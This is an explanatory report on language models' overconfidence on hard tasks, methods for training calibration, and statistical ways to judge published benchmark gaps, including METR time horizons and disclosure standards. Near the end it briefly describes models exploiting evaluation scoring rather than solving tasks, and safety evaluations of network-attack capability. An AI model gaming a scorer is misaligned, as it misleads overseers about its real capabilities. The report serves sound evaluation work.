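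This doesn't prove that reasoning reduces the effect, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as size. Their values also overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper does not count as a reasoning model, had a value of 0.192, while the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.327. LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to see because the margin is part of the question, whereas the wording of a research-level mathematics problem may give no hint that a promising approach will fail.

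Overconfidence also grows with difficulty on ordinary tests. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a standard set and a hard set of tasks in eight fields. Every model was more overconfident on the hard set. For GPT-5.2 mini, overconfidence rose from 11 to 37 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 2.5 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident.

### Confidence moves less than accuracy

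The simplest explanation is that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as tasks get harder, so a gap opens between them. Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model in their study of stated confidence, show how slowly confidence can fall. The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives the model's highest possible average confidence. This equals its actual average confidence if the model was overconfident at every level.

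| Mathematics test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 3.4 | 98% |
| MATH500 | 84.5% | 13.3 | 98% |
| OlympiadBench | 61.4% | 33.3 | 95% |
| MinervaMath | 47.5% | 47.7 | 95% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 52.8 | 88% |

Wang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for calibration, but its confidence still fell too little on harder problems. Between MATH500 and MinervaMath, accuracy fell by 39.1 points and average confidence by only 9.7. Together with the published calibration errors, these drops imply that the model was about 7 points underconfident on MATH500 and 22 or 23 points overconfident on MinervaMath, which are both halves of the hard-easy effect.

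Suppose a model is calibrated on a test where it is right 90% of the time, and its stated confidence falls by a quarter of a point for each point of accuracy it loses. At 50% accuracy, its confidence is 80%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. At 10% accuracy, its confidence is 70%, so it is overconfident by 60 points. OpenAI's o4-mini comes close to this pattern. From GSM8K to HLE, its accuracy fell by 79 points and its confidence by 22, though two tests of one model are weak evidence for the pattern.

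The slope also affects comparisons between versions. If a new version raises accuracy on a hard test from 10% to 30%, its overconfidence on this line falls from 60 to 45 points. That drop could appear in a launch table as better calibration, although the relation between confidence and accuracy hasn't changed.

Michael and colleagues explain the shallow slope by *regression to the mean*. If a model has only a noisy sense of how hard a task is, its best estimate of its chance of success lies between the true chance and the average. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and identifies the kind correctly 75% of the time. When a task looks easy, the model's chance of success is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%, or 70%. When a task looks hard, the chance is 30%. A model that states 70% and 30% is perfectly calibrated. But an evaluator who sorts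 the tasks by actual difficulty will find an average confidence of 60% on the easy tasks and 40% on the hard ones, so the model will look 30 points underconfident on the easy tasks and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones.

Any model that can't judge difficulty perfectly will show some hard-easy effect. But noise in judging difficulty cancels out over the full mix of tasks, and it can't explain why Claude Haiku 3 stated nearly the same confidence on easy and hard LifeEval questions, even though the questions showed how hard they were. That looks more like a habitual level of confidence.

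In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) also found signs of a habitual level of confidence. They compared three older models with the people in a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy. The models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did, and the confidence of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet barely changed. Telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman changed its confidence but hardly changed its accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore suspect that overconfidence on hard tasks has a different cause in models than in people.

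### Calibration that does not carry over

A developer can correct a model's confidence by comparing it with results on graded tasks. If those tasks are easier than the ones the model will face later, the correction fails, even if the model behaves the same way on both. Suppose the model states high confidence for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones on every test. On a test where it is right 90% of the time, 95% of its high-confidence answers are right. On a test where it is right 10% of the time, only 18% are, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

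*Pause and Reflect* (2026) tests such a transfer with a method that makes a model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, which is set to keep errors at a chosen rate. With thresholds set on an easier test, two small models made several times the intended number of errors on a harder one. A third model, which was about equally accurate on both tests, stayed close to the target. Resetting the threshold with 25 graded questions from the new test brought the error rate back under control in every case, although the models then answered fewer questions. In a similar experiment, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports an error rate of 23% for a Qwen model on hard questions, well above the target.

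Training can also make a model underconfident. CalibSFT, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tried, trained Qwen3-8B to use the whole confidence scale. Used alone, it lowered the calibration error on MinervaMath from 48 to 17 points but raised it on GSM8K from 3 to 31. The model was still right 95% of the time on GSM8K but had become far less confident.

### Rewards that favour guessing

Most tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names HLE, GPQA and SWE-bench as examples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading favours guessing over admitting doubt. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. On the hardest tasks, nearly every answer is such a guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state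 how confident a model must be before it answers.

This explains why models answer, but not why they state 90% confidence. If training rewards only correctness, a model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward, so the reward does nothing to correct overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses this kind of reward, made calibration worse.

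The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model for correctness alone does little damage to its calibration. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average calibration error fell from 34 to 32 points on eight mathematics tests, where accuracy rose, and increased from 47 to 52 on eight other tests. The figures imply that average confidence rose by only 2 or 3 points in both groups. Most of the overconfidence was present before this training, though the developer's earlier training may have caused it.

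Some training programs also discard any question that a model gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. This makes sense when the reward is for correctness, because the attempts all earn the same reward and the model can't learn from them. But Wang and colleagues used the same rule with several methods that reward calibration, so the discarded questions included the hardest ones, on which the model most needed to learn to state low confidence.

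### Tests that select confident mistakes

Building a test from tasks that models failed can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 100 of them wrong. If the organisers keep only those 100, the answers it gave have 90% stated confidence and 0% accuracy, so it looks overconfident by 90 points.

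Suppose a later model is also right on 900 of the 1,000 questions, with the same 90% confidence. If its mistakes are unrelated to the older model's, it will solve about 90 of the 100 questions on the test and look calibrated. If it repeats half of the older model's mistakes, it will solve 50 and look 40 points overconfident. The bias weakens as later models stop making the same mistakes. Questions with wrong answer keys are an exception, because they count against every later model that answers them correctly.

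Selecting questions that models failed probably inflates overconfidence on HLE, but it can't explain overconfidence on LifeEval, where the difficulty comes from life tables. It also probably doesn't explain results on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from the history of software projects. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 of these tasks, then asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished code was to be correct.

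| Model | Tasks solved | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

Broken tasks explain part of these gaps. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, as OpenAI's audit might suggest, the success rates on the rest would be 50%, 39% and 31%. The models would still be overconfident by 22 to 46 points.

### Models of late 2026

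More capable models are still overconfident on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%).

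| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its stated probabilities implied it would solve about 54. Those probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by stating 50% every time.

Part of the gap comes from another kind of selection. The model picked problems for which its own estimate was high, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated. Even a model with noisy but unbiased estimates would look somewhat overconfident on such a list. Nobody knows what probabilities the model would have given to the problems it left out.

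The probabilities may still help a mathematician decide where to start. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, and Fisher's exact test on the difference in solve rates gives p = 0.07. The evidence is even weaker because the successes were not independent, since one argument settled two of the nine conjectures and another settled three.

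Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and four other models on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. Each question takes two to five linked look-ups. When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence for every answer. It was right on all 24 attempts at questions with two look-ups but on only 14 of 21 attempts at questions with five, where it was overconfident by at least 23 percentage points.

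Sánchez then hid the same evidence among irrelevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 4 points, but its confidence fell by less than 1. Fable 5's confidence followed its accuracy more closely. Among the answers for which it stated a confidence, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% and average confidence from 92% to 88%. The sample is small, with only seven five-step questions, and the grader marked some correct answers wrong, which exaggerates overconfidence.

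### Where models are calibrated or underconfident

Other studies report good calibration. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and describes their confidence as well calibrated. Accuracy was above 90% for the most confident answers and fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. That pattern shows discrimination more than calibration, and the paper gives no calibration error. The test was also fairly easy, with an average accuracy of 81%. Even on the hardest of the five exams, models averaged 61%, far above the range where the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy appear.

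*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, models typically stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and were right more often than that. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was underconfident in all four categories of question. So low accuracy does not always lead to overconfidence, because a model can state suitably low confidence when the question is obviously one it can't answer.

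Models don't recognise most hard tasks as hard. In *Wrong and More Confident*, they recognised the very hardest tasks on an economics exam, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. Red herrings did the most damage in problems the model had rated as easy.

### What the evidence separates

LifeEval shows that the hard-easy effect can occur without question selection or wrong answer keys. Both add to it on tests such as HLE, although nobody has measured the effect of selection directly. The transfer experiments show that a correction made on easy tasks can fail on hard ones, but they don't explain why the original confidence was too high. The effect of rewards is the least certain. Adding a reward for calibration reduces overconfidence, but that doesn't prove that the lack of one caused it.

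It is also hard to tell a noisy sense of difficulty from a habitual level of confidence, because both make confidence vary too little between tasks. The AUROC helps distinguish them. Kaddour and colleagues found values between 0.51 and 0.58 for confidence in finished code, which means that confidence contained almost no information about which attempts had worked. The value of 0.714 for the conjectures suggests that confidence contained some information but was much too high overall.

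### Rewards for calibration, and why they can fail

Damani and colleagues developed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method that Wang and colleagues used. It subtracts an answer's Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is the result (1 or 0) and c the stated confidence. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, stating 90% gives it an expected reward of −0.63, while stating 10% gives it 0.01. A model that always states its true chance p earns p² on average, so it still gains by being right more often.

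*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty must have a limit. Under a logarithmic penalty, which has none, a model with an even chance of being right would average about −0.19 for its best answer if it gave its confidence honestly as 50%. It would score higher, at 0, for an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, RLCR halved Qwen3-8B's calibration error on MinervaMath, from 48 to 23 points. It barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.61 to 0.62. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries. For a given question and answer, the push on a confidence level i is

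π_i × (u_i − J)

where π_i is the probability that the model states that level, u_i is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average reward over all levels. A level that the model almost never states gets almost no push, however good it would be.

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being right, but states 90% confidence 99% of the time and 10% confidence the other 1%. Training then pushes it towards stating 10% with a strength of about 0.006. If it stated each level half the time, the push would be 0.16, or 25 times as strong. Fewer than 5% of the untrained model's answers state confidence below 50%, so about two thirds of the groups of eight attempts used in training would contain no such answer.

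CalibSFT prepares a model for this kind of training by teaching it to use the whole confidence scale. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result. If the model solved a question in 10 of 50 attempts, a right answer got a target of 60% and a wrong one 10%. They then trained the model on the same number of examples for each target level. The model learned confidence from both right and wrong answers, but it learned reasoning only from the right ones so that it wouldn't imitate its own mistakes.

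Adding this step before RLCR lowered the calibration error on MinervaMath from 23% to 12% and raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73, with almost the same accuracy. It also undid the damage that CalibSFT alone had done on GSM8K, where the calibration error ended at 3 points. Across five training methods and 16 tests, the step lowered calibration error in 61 of 80 cases. The models tested were small and open, and the largest commercial models may respond differently.

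### Asking in a different way

Evaluators who can't retrain a model can change how they ask for its confidence. Xu and colleagues showed models ten questions at a time, asked how many they could answer, and collected the answers separately. They report that this cut GPT-4o's average calibration error by 58.4% compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together.

The paper's averages for two models seem to be swapped. In its subject-by-subject figures, GPT-4o's average error falls from 23.2 to 13.2 points, or 43%, and the 58.4% reduction belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet. A fairer baseline for GPT-4o is the same ten-question format with answers included, where its average error was 17.9 points. The gains were largest on hard subjects. GPT-4o's error fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points on expert-level chemistry but rose from 2.9 to 6.1 on high-school biology. The method therefore works at least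 partly by lowering confidence in general.

Asking agents to forecast their success before they start doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for a forecast before any work on the code, Gemini 3 Pro's average was a 99% chance of success. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models acting as agents in physical or simulated environments predicted nearly complete success before they started. Their estimates afterwards were more accurate but still generally too high, with calibration errors between 9% and 35%.

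Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate themselves on more than confidence, including how much effort a task had taken. Predictions based on effort were less optimistic than those based on confidence. On hard tasks, the best rating for each model, usually effort or ability, had an AUROC 7 to 9 points higher on average than that of confidence. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this gain.

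Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving a probability. This lowered the calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on working code as on faulty code, so looking for bugs had not made it better at telling the two apart. Rescaling its original confidence to match results on these tasks lowered the calibration error to 1 point. But the AUROC was still 0.58, so a user would see a confidence near 35% for most tasks, whether or not the code worked.

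## Judging a published difference from the outside

Most people who compare model versions have only a published table of scores. Without the result on each task, they can't run a paired test, but they can often tell whether a gap is well above its standard error, well below it, or too close to it to judge. They can roughly estimate that standard error from the number of tasks and runs and what any error bars represent. They then need to allow for differences in set-up and for versions that the developer tried but did not publish. A gap that still looks real after these allowances may be too small to matter.

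### Tasks, runs and error bars

A test's documentation usually gives the number of tasks, and readers can check that number against the published scores. On a test with 41 tasks, a single run can score 85.4% (35 tasks) or 87.8% (36 tasks) but nothing in between. A score of 86.6% must therefore be an average of several runs or come from a different number of tasks.

Error bars need more care because developers use the same symbol for different quantities. Arawjo finds in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies, when they draw error bars at all, mostly extend them one standard error each way. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true score, but viewers tend to assume that it almost certainly does.

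If two bars of this kind have equal length and just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, so the gap is only 1.4 times its own standard error. Two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large about one time in six (p = 0.16). Doubling the length of the bars turns them into approximate 95% intervals.

Many published error bars have no clear label. Arawjo quotes Anthropic's description of one set: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." This doesn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. It also suggests that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem but kept the problems fixed, in which case the bars leave out data noise.

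Readers can often work out what an unlabelled error bar shows by comparing it with the standard error from the usual formula. The margins that Scale Labs prints for HLE are about 1.96 times that standard error, so its bars are 95% intervals. A bar much shorter than one standard error may cover only the variation between runs. For example, a score of 67.2% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a standard error of 5.8 points, so a bar of ±2 points would almost certainly cover only that variation.

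Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is a poor test of a difference, even when the intervals are correct. If two intervals of equal length just touch, the difference between the estimates is 2.8 times its standard error and p is about 0.006. Intervals can therefore overlap when the difference is significant, and requiring no overlap is a much stricter test than it looks.

### A two-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam

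Scale Labs uses the overlap rule to rank models on HLE. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose interval lies entirely above its own. The second-highest model scored 46.50 ± 2.00 and the fifth-highest scored 44.52 ± 1.96. Their intervals overlap between 44.50 and 46.48, so they tie. All five models scoring from 44.32% to 46.50% share second place.

Dividing each margin by 1.96 gives standard errors of 1.02 and 1.00 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.02² + 1.00²), or 1.43 points. The 1.98-point gap would then be 1.4 standard errors, so it would not be significant.

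But both models answered questions from the same test, so their errors are not independent. Readers who lack the task-by-task results can use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference about equals the standard error of one model's score. On most of the tests Wang examined, shared difficulty cancelled about half of the combined variance. The table shows how much the choice of method matters, with z defined as the gap divided by its standard error.

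| Method | Lead needed | Result for a lead of 1.98 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals must not overlap | 3.96 points | Tie |
| Unpaired standard error of 1.43 points | 2.80 points | z = 1.4, p = 0.17 |
| Wang's rule, about 1.0 points | About 2.0 points | z ≈ 2, p ≈ 0.05 |

Wang's rule gives a z of 1.98 with one model's standard error and 1.94 with the other's, on either side of the usual threshold of 1.96. The rule is too rough to settle a case this close. It implies that the two models got different results on about 25% of the questions, but z would be 2.2 if the true share were 20% and 1.7 if it were 35%. Scale Labs could resolve this by publishing the results for each question.

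A fault in the data could matter more than the choice of method. The higher-scoring model's margin of error suggests that it skipped about 110 questions. If so, counting those questions as wrong would erase its lead.

Wang's rule also has known exceptions. When models do little better than guess on a multiple-choice test, their successes are nearly unrelated and the unpaired error is more accurate. Two versions derived from the same model may agree on more tasks than the rule assumes, so a smaller gap can be significant. A table therefore cannot give each model one error bar that works for every comparison, because a model's difference from a related version may have much less error than its difference from a competing model.

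As a quick check, the rule implies that with one run of each version on N tasks, a significant lead is at least about 98/√N percentage points when scores are near 50%, and 59/√N when they are near 90%. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, those minimums are 4.4 and 2.6 points. With fewer than about 100 tasks, it is safer to count tasks and apply the exact test, under which a lead of fewer than six tasks is never significant.

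### Allowing for differences in set-up

Scale Labs uses the same prompt and judge model for every entry on the HLE leaderboard. Those scores may not be comparable with a figure from a developer's launch page, because the developer may have used a different prompt or judge, or allowed the model to search the web.

The danger is greater for agents. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding tests until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It bases this advice on its experiment with resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where even moderate changes to the limits moved the score by almost 2 points. Anthropic adds that the effect of the set-up comes on top of ordinary confidence intervals, which already span 1 to 2 points.

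Three points is better read as the minimum difference worth considering than as enough to show that a difference is real. Near a score of 50%, a 95% interval of ±2 points requires about 2,400 independent attempts, many times more than one run of Terminal-Bench provides. On a test as small as Terminal-Bench, a 10-point lead can be noise even when the set-ups match perfectly.

On larger tests, readers still have to allow for both noise and differences in set-up. Suppose two versions score 80% and 76% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The 4-point lead is significant by Wang's rule, which puts the threshold at about 3 points. But if different companies ran the two versions and the set-up could be worth 2 points, the remaining 2 points could be noise. The same lead would be much better evidence if one evaluator had run both versions on the same machines.

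### How many versions the developer tried

If a developer chose which version to release by its score on the same test that a table reports, the published score is probably too high. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions and measures each one independently, with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the versions' true score.

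The developer would normally run all ten versions on the same tasks, which reduces the effect. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score without changing which version wins, so only the remaining noise affects the choice. If Wang's rule holds, that noise is 1.4 points per version and the winner's excess is 2.2 points.

Selection also makes false discoveries more common. If the errors are independent and the old version is as good as the ten new ones, any single new version has a 2.5% chance of a significant lead over it, but the best of the ten has about a 14% chance. A reader who sees only the winner would calculate the usual p-value and have no reason to doubt it.

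*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A few companies could test several variants privately and leave the weaker results unpublished. The paper identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score among them would have been about two standard errors too high. The inflation is harder to calculate when the variants differ in quality, because the developer is partly selecting a version that really is better.

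OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra reports the model's highest score over several effort settings, which is a milder and more visible form of selection. Developers can also choose which tests to report. If two equally capable versions take 20 tests, the new one will score higher on about ten by chance, and a table of only those ten would look like steady progress.

The remedy is to measure the winner again after choosing it. Rerunning the same tasks removes the luck of particular attempts, but a version that happens to suit those tasks keeps its advantage. Testing on new tasks removes both kinds of luck, so an outside evaluator who tests the released version on private tasks provides better evidence than the developer's table, even if the evaluator's error bar is somewhat wider.

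### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

The evaluation group METR has few hard tasks with which to compare model versions. Its *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs every task six times, fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

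Six runs reduce prediction noise, but much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would help only with the last group. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In a March analysis, METR (2026) still described intervals that often extend a factor of two in both directions.

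The intervals widen when a model can do most of the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because the collection has few tasks that the model clearly can't do. The data therefore barely show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The human times for many of the longest tasks are also guessed rather than measured. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this collection of tasks.

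By November 2026, METR was using new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and say that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Readers can compare two versions even when the interval around each horizon is wide. Both versions attempt the same tasks and METR uses the same human times for both, so they share some of the error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time, which depends on the ratios between horizons, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

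That result is a reason to trust the ratio of two horizons more than either horizon alone. But if stronger programmers tried the harder tasks, the human times would be too short mainly for the longer tasks, and the error would no longer cancel when comparing a weaker version with a stronger one. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### What pooling tests gains and assumes

If no single test has enough hard tasks, a reader can combine several. Wang recommends dividing the gap on each test by its own standard error and then combining the resulting z-scores. With equal weights for k tests,

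combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

Suppose a new version leads on three tests with z-scores of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9. None of these is significant alone, but the combined z-score is 3.6/√3, or about 2.1, which is significant. A plain average of the scores can be noisier than the score on a single test. For scores near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points on a test with 10,000 questions and 3.9 points on HumanEval, which has 164 tasks. The average of the two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, four times that of the larger test alone.

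The combined z assumes that the errors on the tests are independent. This is reasonable for noise when the tests use different tasks, but a harness or a server fault that favours one version may do so on all three tests, and pooling then makes a bias look like strong evidence. The tests also have to be a fair selection, and a launch table includes only those the developer chose to show.

The best-known pooled measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks to place models on one scale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score a week later. Pooling doesn't make up for a lack of hard tasks in the component tests. A test on which both models solve nearly everything adds little information about which is better, so a comparison at the top of the index depends on the few tests that still separate them.

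An overall score can also hide opposite results. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software tests. Someone choosing a model for programming by the overall index would pick the wrong one, however small the index's error. Index scores also change. By November, Epoch AI had raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 169, a change larger than its original lead over Fable 5.1.

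### Whether the gap would matter

With enough tasks, a difference of a tenth of a point can be statistically significant, so a reader also has to ask what the difference would change in practice. The benchmark scale gives little help with this. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, but a point on a benchmark may correspond to a large gain in real ability or almost none.

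Time horizons use a more natural unit but have a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It is therefore much easier for a model's time horizon to increase from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

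The most direct check is to try both versions on the work they are meant to do. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A company that needs that standard would have to check the output of either of the top two, so a difference of a point or two on the index is unlikely to affect its choice. Price, speed or how reliable a model's stated confidence is may matter more. For example, the two HLE models that tie on accuracy have calibration errors of 20 and 51.

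### When a gap within the noise should count

A significance test protects against announcing an improvement that isn't there. When the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, missing a real increase may be the worse mistake.

Suppose an old version solves 10 of 50 network-attack tasks and a new one solves 14, with seven tasks solved only by the new version and three only by the old. The exact test gives p = 0.34, which is far from statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 20 percentage points, and with a uniform prior the probability that the new version is better is 89%. If extra safeguards cost a tenth as much as the expected harm from releasing a more dangerous version without them, they are worth adding when the new version has more than a 10% chance of being more dangerous. The 89% includes increases too small to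 be dangerous, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter.

Acting on every such result would be burdensome, because the new version would win at least seven of the ten discordant tasks 17% of the time even if the two versions were equally able. It is sensible to start with a lighter response, such as more runs, harder tasks or a delay, and to impose heavy restrictions only if the evidence holds up.

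Evaluators already make safety judgments from evidence that wouldn't meet a benchmark's usual standard. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic reported in a questionnaire and an interview. One task can't show how the two versions would compare on a different sample of tasks, but it can be enough reason to investigate. METR later published a broader assessment that used much more of Anthropic's internal information.

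Faulty tasks are especially dangerous in safety evaluations, where a version that has mastered a dangerous skill could look limited only because many of the tasks are impossible to pass. OpenAI uses evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for safety.

Reading the attempts helps with such problems. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may have exploited the scoring rather than solved the task. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. An attack transcript may show that the model failed only at the last of ten steps, or that it refused at the first. Both attempts score 0, but the one that reached the last step is a much stronger warning.

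Readers can misjudge transcripts, so it helps to hide which version produced each attempt. The evaluation also still needs enough tasks, because transcripts only show what happened in the attempts the evaluator has, and other tasks might have gone differently.

### What a report should disclose

METR (2025) describes two existing disclosure standards that its staff contributed to. STREAM covers what companies should disclose about how they ran an evaluation, and focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

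The most useful thing to publish with a comparison between versions is the result of every attempt at every task. Wang asks leaderboards to do this, ideally with several attempts per task, so that outsiders can separate prediction noise from data noise. If the tasks are secret, the evaluator can identify them by number and still publish the results. If that isn't possible either, the wins, losses and number of tasks are enough for a paired test of single runs.

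A reader also needs the following:

- the number of runs, and any tasks that the evaluator left out or ran again, with the reasons
- what each error bar shows, how the evaluator calculated it, and whether it includes data noise
- the model settings, prompt, harness release, provider and dates for each version
- the guaranteed memory, the level at which the system stops an attempt, and the time limit
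- the grading method, including any judge model and its prompt, and known faults in the answer key
- how many versions, settings and tests the developer tried, and how it chose the ones in the table
- the number of refusals, infrastructure failures and scores that reviewers changed, separately for each version
- who ran the evaluation, who paid for it, and whether the developer could edit the text
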